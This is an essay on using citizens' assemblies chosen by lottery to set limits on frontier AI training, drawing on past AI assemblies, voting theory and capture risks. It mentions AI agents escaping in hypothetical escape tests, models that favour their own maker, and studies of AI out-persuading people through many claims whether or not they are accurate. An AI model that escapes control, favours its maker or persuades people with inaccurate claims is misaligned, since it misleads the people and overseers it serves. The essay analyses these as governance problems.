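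Evaluators could report the score and both error rates instead of a verdict, and let the members set the cutoff. This would work for one or two large choices, but an evaluation involves hundreds, such as which tasks to include and how long to let an agent keep trying. Members could review only the few choices most likely to change the result, and they would need experts to identify those.

### What the mathematics supports

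The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical defence of group judgement in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and 101 members vote on it independently. If each member has probability p of being right, the chance of a correct majority is the chance that at least 51 of them are right:

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

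Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 101. If each member has a 55% chance of being right (p = 0.55), slightly better than a coin toss, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 members, the figure is above 99.9%.

But if each member has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding members lowers that further. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust an assembly until someone has shown that its members do better than chance on the question they are deciding. They might not do better than chance on a technical question with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a model that passed every test is safe.

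Members also have to make their errors independently, which is hard to arrange when they all hear the same witnesses. Suppose one engineer briefs everybody. Three times out of four, his explanation helps, and each member has a 60% chance of being right. Otherwise it misleads them, and each has a 40% chance. Each member's average chance is still 55%, but the majority is now right only about 74% of the time. Adding members could never raise that above 75%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong when the engineer misleads it. In this example, a second engineer who catches the first one's mistakes would improve the majority's accuracy more than another 900 members would.

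Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can escape is such a question, but there may be no correct answer to how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

Landemore relied more on a different argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013), that a group with many ways of thinking can outperform a group of the cleverest individuals. She took it from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, computer agents looked for the highest of 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random height. Each agent had its own rule for which points to check next, and when one got stuck, the next took over from the same point. Teams of ten agents picked at random reached slightly higher points on average than teams of the ten best agents. The best agents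 had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). They assumed that whenever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random group will include all the agents it needs, so it always finds the best solution. The group of "best" agents, drawn from an enormous pool, consists of copies of the single best one, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson concluded that the theorem was trivial and that applying it to real groups was a mistake. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness, but the philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

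Even if Singer is right, the model fits an assembly on AI poorly. The model's agents all had some ability at the task and could recognise a higher point when they reached one. If an engineer proposes a better escape test, the bus driver may not be able to tell that it is better. But he knows what happens to a city when its payment system fails for a day, and a nurse knows how long a ward can manage without computers. Diversity should therefore help an assembly list the harms an escaped AI agent could cause, but it is unlikely to help members estimate how often agents escape.

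### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence laypeople can use to compare experts: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications each has, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

Several of these are weak for frontier AI. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Many of the best-informed witnesses work for AI companies or own shares in them. Goldman points out that a layperson learns little from counting experts if they all adopted the view from the same source. But witnesses do have records on smaller questions, such as their predictions two years ago of what tasks agents could do by now. Organisers could give members each witness's dated predictions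 alongside what happened.

Members don't always have to decide which experts are right. Suppose one group of specialists estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a training run ends in a serious escape, and another estimates 1 in 10. If members would accept no more than 1 in 1,000, they should refuse the run whichever group is right. The dispute matters only if their limit lies between the two estimates. Facilitators could ask members to set a limit before they hear any estimates, which would also stop them from adjusting it to suit a witness they like.

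When the dispute matters, opposing witnesses could write a joint page on what they agree on and what measurement would settle the rest. If a two-month test could settle the disagreement, members can require the test instead of guessing the result.

### Two assemblies on AI

Lay members of two European assemblies have already deliberated on AI, though both assemblies had broader questions than the pace of AI development. The details come mainly from the organisers' own reports, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne.

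| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Question | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what to focus on for five years | Members' concerns and expectations about AI, and proposals based on them |
| Briefing | Demonstrations of 15 applications, then answers from experts | Talks by an EPFL professor and a policy specialist, and a discussion with two members of parliament |
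| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |
| Measured change | More trust in AI, less worry | A more favourable view of AI |
| Knowledge test | None reported | None reported |

The Belgian organisers deliberately did not brief members on how AI works. They thought technical details would soon be out of date, that an opening lecture would frame the discussion, and that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), which draws on observation of the sessions, reports that members began deliberating without a common understanding of AI, and that an early reading and viewing list included the television series Black Mirror and a book by the president of Microsoft. Few of the more than 40 experts were critics of the technology, and the organisers changed the speakers late in the process to balance what they considered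 excessive criticism from members. Petit and Oleart set out to show that the panel lent support to existing EU policy, so they were probably looking for faults, but the organisers' own report confirms that members were not briefed on how AI works.

The members still found at least one specific problem that legislators could act on. They learned that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk because they threaten elections and reputations. On taxes and monopolies, the members admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view and proposed a separate panel, which was more useful than a confident tax plan would have been. One member said they did not know enough to treat the economy as a topic of its own.

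The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet the members warned in their text of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Their answers may have changed because they learned that their fears were exaggerated, or because they saw 15 demonstrations of useful products. Without a knowledge test or a comparison group, it is impossible to distinguish between these explanations.

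The Swiss members spent much of their first two days learning. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. The members then narrowed eight groups of issues to five and drafted proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. In the exit survey, 39 members rated the facilitators' neutrality at 10.1 out of 11. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Nenad Stojanović of the University of Geneva, whose association ran the process, describes an assembly as a mechanism that "transforms intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". This assembly may have done that, but members' satisfaction and a warmer view of AI are not evidence that it did.

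Tim Davies of Connected by Data attended the Belgian launch. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024), he noted that many of the nine messages resembled the findings of a People's Panel on AI that his organisation had held in Britain a few months earlier. The similarity could mean that different publics want the same things from AI, or that people given a broad question and a short briefing tend to write down what they already believed.

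### No assembly yet on catastrophe or pacing

Neither assembly made proposals about catastrophic risk or the speed of frontier development. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members call for limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves, and suggest that AI may be moving too fast for politics. But none of their proposals deals with how companies test models or when they should stop.

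No lottery-selected assembly appears to have been held on either subject in 2025 or 2026. An EU panel of about 150 people made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among many, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in spring 2026 with 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public. The event was not a citizens' assembly, but its participants called for a standing British one on AI.

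The nearest technical precedent is genome editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. As with frontier AI, a few specialists could take a step that would affect other countries and might be irreversible, since edited genes can pass to later generations. John Dryzek, Dianne Nicol, Simon Niemeyer and colleagues responded in Science in 2020 with *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, which proposed a global assembly of at least 100 people, none of them scientists, policymakers or activists working in the field.

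National juries followed in Australia and Britain. About two dozen Australians met in Canberra for four days in June 2021. In Britain, 21 people with experience of genetic conditions met in September 2022, and 17 of them voted to ask the government to consider changing the law so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious conditions. The global assembly does not appear to have met.

The British vote suggests that lay members can reach a specific answer about a difficult technology without all agreeing. But these members had lived with genetic conditions, so they knew more about the subject than most people and were not representative of the population. They also had an easier task than an AI assembly would. Britain already had a law for them to accept or reject, and embryo editing would not change much between the first briefing and the vote, whereas a new AI model could make a briefing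 out of date in a month.

### Evidence that members cannot see

Even a well-briefed member may need information that would be dangerous to share. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* warns that giving members the details needed to diagnose a technical incident could create new hazards.

British courts have a partial solution. In some national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer known as a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of someone who may not see it. An assembly could choose two cleared specialists with opposing views to read the file, question the company's engineers and write a joint summary that marks where they disagree. Members might then learn that an agent escaped through a flaw the company has since fixed, and that the specialists disagree about whether similar flaws remain.

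This protects the secret, but it leaves 100 people dependent on two, who might make the same mistake. It would be even harder to arrange between rival countries. Washington is unlikely to clear a specialist whom Chinese members trust, and Beijing is just as unlikely to clear an American. Landemore and Tang want an assembly to reassure both governments, but neither government has much reason to believe a verdict based on a file it cannot read.

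Organisers could reduce the problem by putting the burden of proof on the company. To exceed an agreed limit, it would have to make its case with evidence that members could see. That would encourage companies to disclose more, though it could penalise an honest company whose best evidence is dangerous to disclose. For those cases, members could set the standard in public and let inspectors with security clearance decide whether the company had met it.

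### A learning programme in order

Suppose the assembly has to decide what a company must show about its control of existing models before training a stronger one. Its members could work through the question in four stages over five weekends.

On the first weekend, members learn what training is, what agents do and how an escape test works, and they watch an agent attempt one. They also practise with risks expressed as counts, such as 3 escapes in 1,000 runs, because many people find percentages harder. Two specialists who disagree about the danger write the briefing together and both sign it. The Belgian organisers worried that technical details would go out of date. That worry applies to the names and scores of models, but much less to how a test can miss something.

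On the second weekend, opposing witnesses answer one another in front of the members. Each must first state the other's best argument to the other's satisfaction, then say what evidence would change their own mind. Witnesses also disclose who pays them.

**Members' own questions.** Members write their questions in their table groups, without any witness in the room, and get answers before they start drafting on the third weekend. Petit and Oleart's account of a 2023 European panel on virtual worlds shows why the timing matters. Experts there answered members' questions only after the members had begun work on their recommendations, and an improvisational theatre group gave comic answers alongside the experts. One member was still asking what the metaverse was during the final drafting.

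AI tools could help at this stage, for example by sorting hundreds of questions or turning a long briefing into audio. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) distinguish such uses from tools that weigh competing views for members or give them conclusions. They see reasoning with evidence as a skill that people develop through practice, so a tool that does the reasoning leaves members less able to defend their own decision. In an assembly on AI, members would also have to ask which company made the tool.

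**Fact-checking.** Between the fourth and fifth weekends, two checkers with opposing views mark false or unsupported statements in the draft. They may not comment on whether a recommendation is wise, and the members decide what to change.

The Belgian report shows why somebody should check the members' claims line by line. The members wrote that a video with 14 billion views had used as much energy as all the households in Ghent use in a year. Ghent has roughly 125,000 households, and if each uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, the claim works out to 31 watt-hours per view. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2020 that an hour of streaming used about 77 watt-hours, so the claim would be right only if the average view lasted about 24 minutes. The only video with that many views at the time was a children's song of about two minutes. Experts had commented on the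 members' draft, but the claim stayed in the final report.

The lottery also makes it easy to measure what members learn. In the invented national assembly, 800 people volunteered and 100 got seats. Organisers could give the same 20 factual questions to the members and to some of the other 700, before the first weekend and after the last. Organisers of deliberative polls have long used factual questions in this way. If members went from 8 correct answers to 14 while similar volunteers went from 8 to 9, the programme probably taught them something. That result would answer part of Brennan's objection, though it would not show that the members' decision was right.

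### Signs that the learning failed

If a recommendation would make just as much sense for another technology, the members may not have needed the briefing to write it. The Belgian report's statement that "AI must help people without replacing them" could have been written about weaving machines in 1820. The request to reclassify deepfakes wouldn't make sense for another technology, which suggests the briefing helped. A general principle can be worth stating, but if a report consists mostly of general principles, the witnesses have had little effect.

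Recommendations can also show the opposite problem, when they repeat what one witness said. The Swiss members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. Their main lecturer came from EPFL, which was also the organiser, and his talk had covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The members may have had good reasons of their own, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. To find out whether a witness has swayed members, organisers could have half the tables hear that witness first and the other half hear an opponent first. If each half's draft follows the witness it heard first, the members have not yet learned to weigh the two witnesses against each other.

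A large majority can also vote for something that few of them understand well. Before the final vote, organisers could ask each member to write down the best argument against the option they prefer. If 82 people are about to vote for 10,000 escape tests and only a handful can explain the possible downsides of the delay, they need another weekend to discuss the question.

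## Keeping companies, governments and organisers from steering the outcome

An assembly member who can explain the downsides of a delay may have learned them from someone with a stake in the vote. A limit on training could cost an AI company billions of dollars, and a government that wants its own companies to win has a similar interest in the result. Defenders of lotteries think random selection makes a public body unusually hard for outside interests to capture.

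### Why a lottery should resist capture

Guerrero argued in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021) that companies and donors can easily capture representatives whom voters are not watching. In *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (December 2025), Guerrero wrote that the interests of large, wealthy donors dominate both American parties. The AI industry has joined those donors. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules for AI.

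Money would buy much less influence over members chosen by lottery than over elected politicians. Members have no campaign to fund or seat to keep, and a company cannot befriend them years ahead because nobody knows who they will be. The political theorist Samuel Bagg adds in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that ordinary people don't share the blind spots of a political class whose members all move in the same social circles.

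Members will need jobs after they serve, and an AI company could reward them with very good ones. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, points out that such rewards could capture members of a lottery body as well as politicians. Guerrero proposes safeguards, but the reviewer asks why they would not work equally well on politicians. If they would, the lottery's advantage is that it removes the kinds of capture that elections themselves create.

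Secrecy is also weaker in a global draw than in a national one. In 2021, the hosts found 675 candidates for 100 seats, so anyone who saw their list and approached a person on it would have had about a one in seven chance of reaching a future member. An organiser should therefore keep the pool secret and hold the final draw shortly before the first meeting.

Outright bribery would be cheap. A $5,000 bribe is more than a year's income for a member who earns $10 a day. Under a 75-vote rule, a company could block a proposal by bribing 26 members, for a total of $130,000. But if each of them had a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be only about 6%. Bagg similarly argues that cash bribes and threats are much easier to police than the career incentives that sway officials. Detection depends on members having a safe way to report an approach, including one from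 their own government.

### Influence over the people around the members

Critics reply that influence would move to the people who frame the question, choose the witnesses, run the discussion and write the draft. A company has little reason to bribe 26 members if it can persuade one official to leave an option off the ballot.

Bagg shares this worry about any lottery body that makes laws. Members would need years to learn the job, giving their trainers many chances to steer them. Shorter terms would make members depend even more on how organisers framed the issues. Regulators who rely on an industry for information often end up favouring it, and Bagg sees no reason lay members would be less likely to do the same.

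Guerrero would create 20 single-issue bodies, according to Greene's review of *Lottocracy* (2026), and each would have less to learn. Bagg objects that somebody would still have to decide where one issue ends and another begins, and which issues deserve scarce money, probably out of public view. An assembly on frontier AI would have the same problem, because whoever wrote its mandate would decide whether it covered military systems and whether members could discuss the electricity that data centres take from other users.

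Bagg proposes using lotteries for oversight instead. His citizen oversight juries would meet for a few days or weeks, hear an advocate for each side, and answer one yes-or-no question. The question and the burden of proof would be fixed in advance, and people drawn for the jury would have to serve.

Suppose evaluators allow a company to exceed an agreed training limit, and a safety group claims that the evaluators ignored failed escape tests to please the company. A jury would decide whether the group had shown that the evaluators probably favoured the company over the safety rule. Depending on its powers, the jury could then cancel the permission or send the case to judges or experts for review. The jurors would not need a view on how fast AI should advance. Bagg thinks people can often tell that a decision violates the public interest even when they are unsure what the public interest requires.

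His design leaves organisers little to decide. Jurors also know which side each advocate is on, whereas they might not notice bias in a supposedly neutral teacher. Of the proposals so far, it guards best against capture, but it would be hard to apply worldwide. A jury needs an official decision to review and a rule to judge it by, and no world authority yet makes either for frontier AI. Nobody could compel people to serve on a global jury. The two sides would also need similar resources, or a company's lawyers might far outnumber the campaigners opposing them.

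Bagg's own main concern is that an extra body with a veto could protect the status quo. In AI, the effect would depend on which decisions the jury could review. A jury that could cancel only permissions to train would slow the companies down, while one that could cancel only limits would help them. Allowing challenges to both kinds of decision would avoid a built-in bias for or against the companies.

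Somebody would still have to set the limit, and Bagg would generally leave policy to elected and appointed officials. A lottery body that decided how much risk is acceptable would have a broader task than a jury, so its supporters would have to accept more opportunities for capture and guard against each one.

### What the AI companies did with public input

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked the public how AI products should behave. Meta began in 2022 with a forum on harassment in virtual reality, held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Meta chose the subject. Participants broadly wanted platforms to act against repeated harassment, even in members-only spaces.

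The next two forums were about generative AI, which produces text and images. Landemore writes that each had more than 1,000 participants, but Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, counts 1,500 in total, from six countries. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab, so her figure is probably based on closer knowledge. She reports that participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

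In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal AI guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta had by then held two public forums on AI, but neither appears to have considered that rule. Press reports about the guidelines prompted Siu to write her article. She took them as a reminder that small groups often set such rules behind closed doors.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 was mainly a competition to design methods for collecting public views. OpenAI chose the broad subject, how AI should behave within the limits of the law, and gave ten teams $100,000 each. The teams produced prototypes, and OpenAI then set up a small group to continue the work. Landemore complains that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should respond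 to difficult requests and compared their answers with its own rulebook. It changed some passages of the rulebook but declined or postponed other changes.

Anthropic went furthest in connecting public input to a model. In 2023, it ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements on how an AI model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained a model on the public constitution, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's.

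The result was promising, but Anthropic did not make public drafting a regular practice. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had interviewed far more people in 2025 about how they used AI and what they hoped for, but it did not ask them to write or approve the constitution.

The newest format brings several companies together, as in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents that Stanford announced in 2025 with Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft. With six companies involved, no single one can end the forum by leaving. However, all six have an interest in people accepting AI agents, so an assembly on the pace of AI development would also need funders with other interests.

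These companies influenced the results mainly by choosing the subject beforehand and deciding afterwards what to use. None of them asked participants whether it should build a stronger model, or how soon. There is no sign that any of them manipulated its participants.

### Guarding each stage

An organiser who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the funder, even if the funder never asks for anything. A levy on all frontier companies, paid several years in advance to independent trustees, would remove most of that pressure, but it would probably require laws in several countries and could take years to arrange. Until then, the organisers could cap each source at 10% of their budget, though this might leave too little money for good translation. The protection has failed if a funder can cut the budget after an unwelcome vote, and an earlier warning sign is a refusal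 to publish the organisers' contracts with funders.

Whoever sets the agenda can decide the result by choosing the order of votes, as Condorcet also showed. Suppose 99 members choose between a firm limit on training, a conditional limit and no limit.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Firm limit | Conditional limit | No limit |
| 33 | Conditional limit | No limit | Firm limit |
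| 33 | No limit | Firm limit | Conditional limit |

A firm limit beats a conditional one by 66 votes to 33, a conditional limit beats having no limit by the same margin, and having no limit beats a firm limit. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third option always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which option to save for last, without changing anyone's mind.

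The organisers could hold all three votes and publish them, although members might then have to accept that no option has won. Members also need some control over which options they vote on. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of former assembly members chooses the subjects for new assemblies. A global assembly could copy this, or let members add an option on the first weekend if two-thirds of them agree. That would take time away from the original question and could make a precise mandate vague again. If members ask for the option that would most harm the convener's interests and it never reaches a vote, someone has probably taken control of the agenda.

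**Witnesses.** Some witnesses may have ties to AI companies, and many of the specialists who warn of catastrophe depend on a few wealthy donors who share their concern. An organiser could ask each side to nominate the same number of witnesses, and let members call several more. Equal numbers could make a fringe view look as respectable as one that most specialists hold, so witnesses should also tell members how many of their colleagues disagree with their view.

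Governments can steer this stage without paying for it, by denying a witness a visa or briefing their own citizens before a session. Video testimony would get around a visa denial. Private briefings are harder to prevent, but members from one country who repeat the same unusual phrases at different tables may have been briefed. An organiser who refuses members' requests for witnesses without giving a reason is a clearer sign of interference.

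**Facilitation.** In the 2021 assembly, many members treated the facilitator as a teacher, so even a raised eyebrow could influence them. Organisers can assign facilitators to tables by lottery and move them every weekend, although moving them makes it harder for shy members to build trust with one person. Recordings would let an independent reviewer check for steering, but members from authoritarian states might speak less freely if recorded, so the reviewer should keep the recordings sealed and delete them after a fixed period. If several tables change direction soon after the same facilitator arrives, the reviewer should listen to those sessions first.

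**Drafting.** Anthropic's researchers had to combine duplicate statements, leave out irrelevant ones and reword the rest to train a model on them. Any large group's statements need similar editing, and small changes can matter. If members write that no company may exceed the limit before it passes the tests, an editor could turn this into a request that companies avoid exceeding it "where feasible". A drafting group chosen by lot from the members could approve every change and publish the earlier versions, though its text might be clumsy and the work would take most of a weekend. If the final version contains a qualification that no member proposed, that is evidence of capture.

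**Selective use.** A company could adopt the three cheapest of ten recommendations and advertise that it had listened to the world. To make this harder, the organisers could publish a numbered list of the recommendations with the company's answer to each, and pay members to meet again six months later to judge the answers. They could also require the company to mention the rejected recommendations whenever it cites the assembly. Some companies would refuse these terms. If a company announces how many recommendations it accepted but not which ones it rejected, readers should check whether it rejected the most expensive ones.

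Organisers have their own interests too. A successful assembly improves their reputation and brings them more work, so they may avoid conflict or exaggerate how satisfied members were. Someone with no prospect of running the next assembly should evaluate this one, even though an outsider will take longer to understand what happened.

### AI as facilitator and drafter

AI could do some of this work at much lower cost. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system nicknamed the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each person would endorse each draft. The members criticise the draft with the most predicted support, and the system revises it.

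The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. About 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and they rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many participants' views moved closer together. But 56% is not far above an even split, and the human mediators were other participants, whereas an assembly would employ trained facilitators.

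*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but tended to give minorities too much weight after it had processed the criticisms. That might protect members whom others had ignored, but it could also soften a recommendation that 85 out of 100 members wanted, without their knowing why.

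*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. In an assembly on AI, a system that searches for the statement most people will endorse could easily settle on a "responsible pace", because a specific rule would lose votes. To guard against this, facilitators could ask the system for the clearest statement of each side's position and leave the members to write the compromise.

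AI facilitation could also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join deliberations run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. Those refusals might not matter much in an assembly on housing, but in one on frontier AI they would remove many of the people most likely to vote for strict limits.

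### Whose values the drafter has

In June 2026, The Economist gave 25 leading models the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, which researchers use to compare cultures in more than 100 countries. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) ("Chatbots are moderately progressive") reports that the models were often more secular, and more concerned about the environment and civil rights, than the average person in any country surveyed. One model from Google and one from the Chinese company Alibaba were more progressive on those subjects than Sweden, the most progressive country. None of the models reflected the values typical of Africa or Latin America.

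*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found that models, including Chinese ones, tend to express Western values more than those of other populations. If an assembly with three-quarters of its members from Asia and Africa used a model to edit its draft, the model would therefore tend to express values unlike those of most members. This might not noticeably affect a recommendation about escape tests, but it might matter a great deal in one about which uses of AI a society should forbid.

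Members may also get different answers depending on their language. Il Post cites a May 2026 study in Nature that tested models in 38 languages. Answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were closer to the local government's position than answers in English. A Chinese member and an American member could therefore ask the same model about the AI race and bring different accounts of it to the discussion.

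Models may be biased about AI too. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* on research in which models such as GPT-4 were far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. Newer models could differ, so organisers would have to test any model they planned to use. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tests models by asking them which of two companies they would rather see gain influence. An assembly should not use a model that prefers its own maker.

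Even an unbiased model would create a conflict of interest if its maker were one of the companies under review. If Google's model drafted a rule that was expensive for OpenAI, OpenAI could reasonably object even if the model had not favoured Google. Landemore suggests having models from different companies debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she concedes that a few companies would still control them all. If organisers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, its maker could not change it halfway through the assembly. The model might still have its maker's biases, and organisers would have to pay engineers to run it. Organisers could give half the tables a human drafter and compare the two sets of drafts before relying on the model.

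### AI that argues better than people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did.

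Coaching the debaters did not close the gap between them and the AI. The gap closed when the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long over them. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Persuasion depended more on how many claims there were than on how many were accurate, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when an AI or a person was giving them false information.

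A shift of a few percentage points could easily change a close vote. Suppose a proposal to loosen a limit on training needs 75 of 100 votes to pass and 60 members support it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If the 40 opponents switched at those rates, the proposal would pass with about 79 votes after they talked to an AI, but fail with about 70 to 74 after they talked to a human.

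This example probably overstates the danger, because nobody argued the other side in those conversations, and assembly members would hear both sides. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months. But an assembly votes within weeks, so the fading would come too late to change its decision. It might even leave members unable to explain their votes.

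An assembly could ban AI from arguing for any option and restrict it to tasks such as translation. If members want to question a chatbot, the organisers could limit the length and speed of its answers and have another model argue the opposite case. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so these limits would only reduce the problem. Organisers would also lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive to them.

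Members will still have chatbots on their phones between weekends, many made by the companies they are judging. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Organisers could ask the most popular chatbots the same 50 questions about training limits every week, in every member's language, and publish any changes in the answers. This would expose a company that altered its model just before the vote, but it would miss arguments tailored to individual members.

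## Deliberating fast enough for AI

One objection to an assembly is that companies would replace the AI systems it was considering before it reached an answer. By the last weekend, the chatbots on members' phones may be more capable than the models their first witness described.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Two 2026 publications, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow eightfold over a twelve-month assembly. If a model could do eight-hour tasks when governments commissioned the assembly, its successor could do tasks that take a person eight working days by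 the time governments responded to it.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, the horizon would grow only 3.3-fold in the same year.

### How much to read into the time horizon

Most work requires a success rate above 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The measurements are also noisy. Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* reports that METR's range for the next version, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a bigger difference than the change expected over a year.

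The tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they seldom penalise mistakes and never involve working with other agents, and concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers. That goes too far, since a steady rise on easily marked tasks is still progress, but data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI, used by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the complaint some support. The tasks AI could complete were much shorter than the trend predicted, and the length of task it could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had expected.

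Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") summarises METR's report. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If the estimate is right, a twelve-month assembly would span about two years of progress at the old rate.

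These figures don't measure danger. An agent that can work for eight times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might be able to finish an attack that earlier models always abandoned halfway.

### Mandates that go out of date

A rule tied to a capability goes out of date fastest. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 12 hours when the assembly meets, and members vote that any model above 16 hours must pass escape tests run by outsiders. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models will reach 96 hours a year later. The rule would then cover every model with more than a sixth of that horizon, including many ordinary products the members did not have in mind. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so companies could dispute which models the rule covered.

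A decision that no company may run more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a serious escape would still make sense a year later, although evaluators would need new tests to apply it. Bans on particular uses, such as letting AI decide alone whether to launch a nuclear weapon, should last longer because the reasons for them have little to do with how capable the model is. People might accept more risk once AI has cured a disease, or less after a serious accident. Those changes would be a reason for members to meet again after a few years, whereas a capability threshold could need revising before the assembly ended.

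Amodei's proposed law leaves room for this division. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI"), a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. The essay gives no numbers. An assembly could decide how much safety is enough and leave the agency to update the numbers.

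### A realistic calendar

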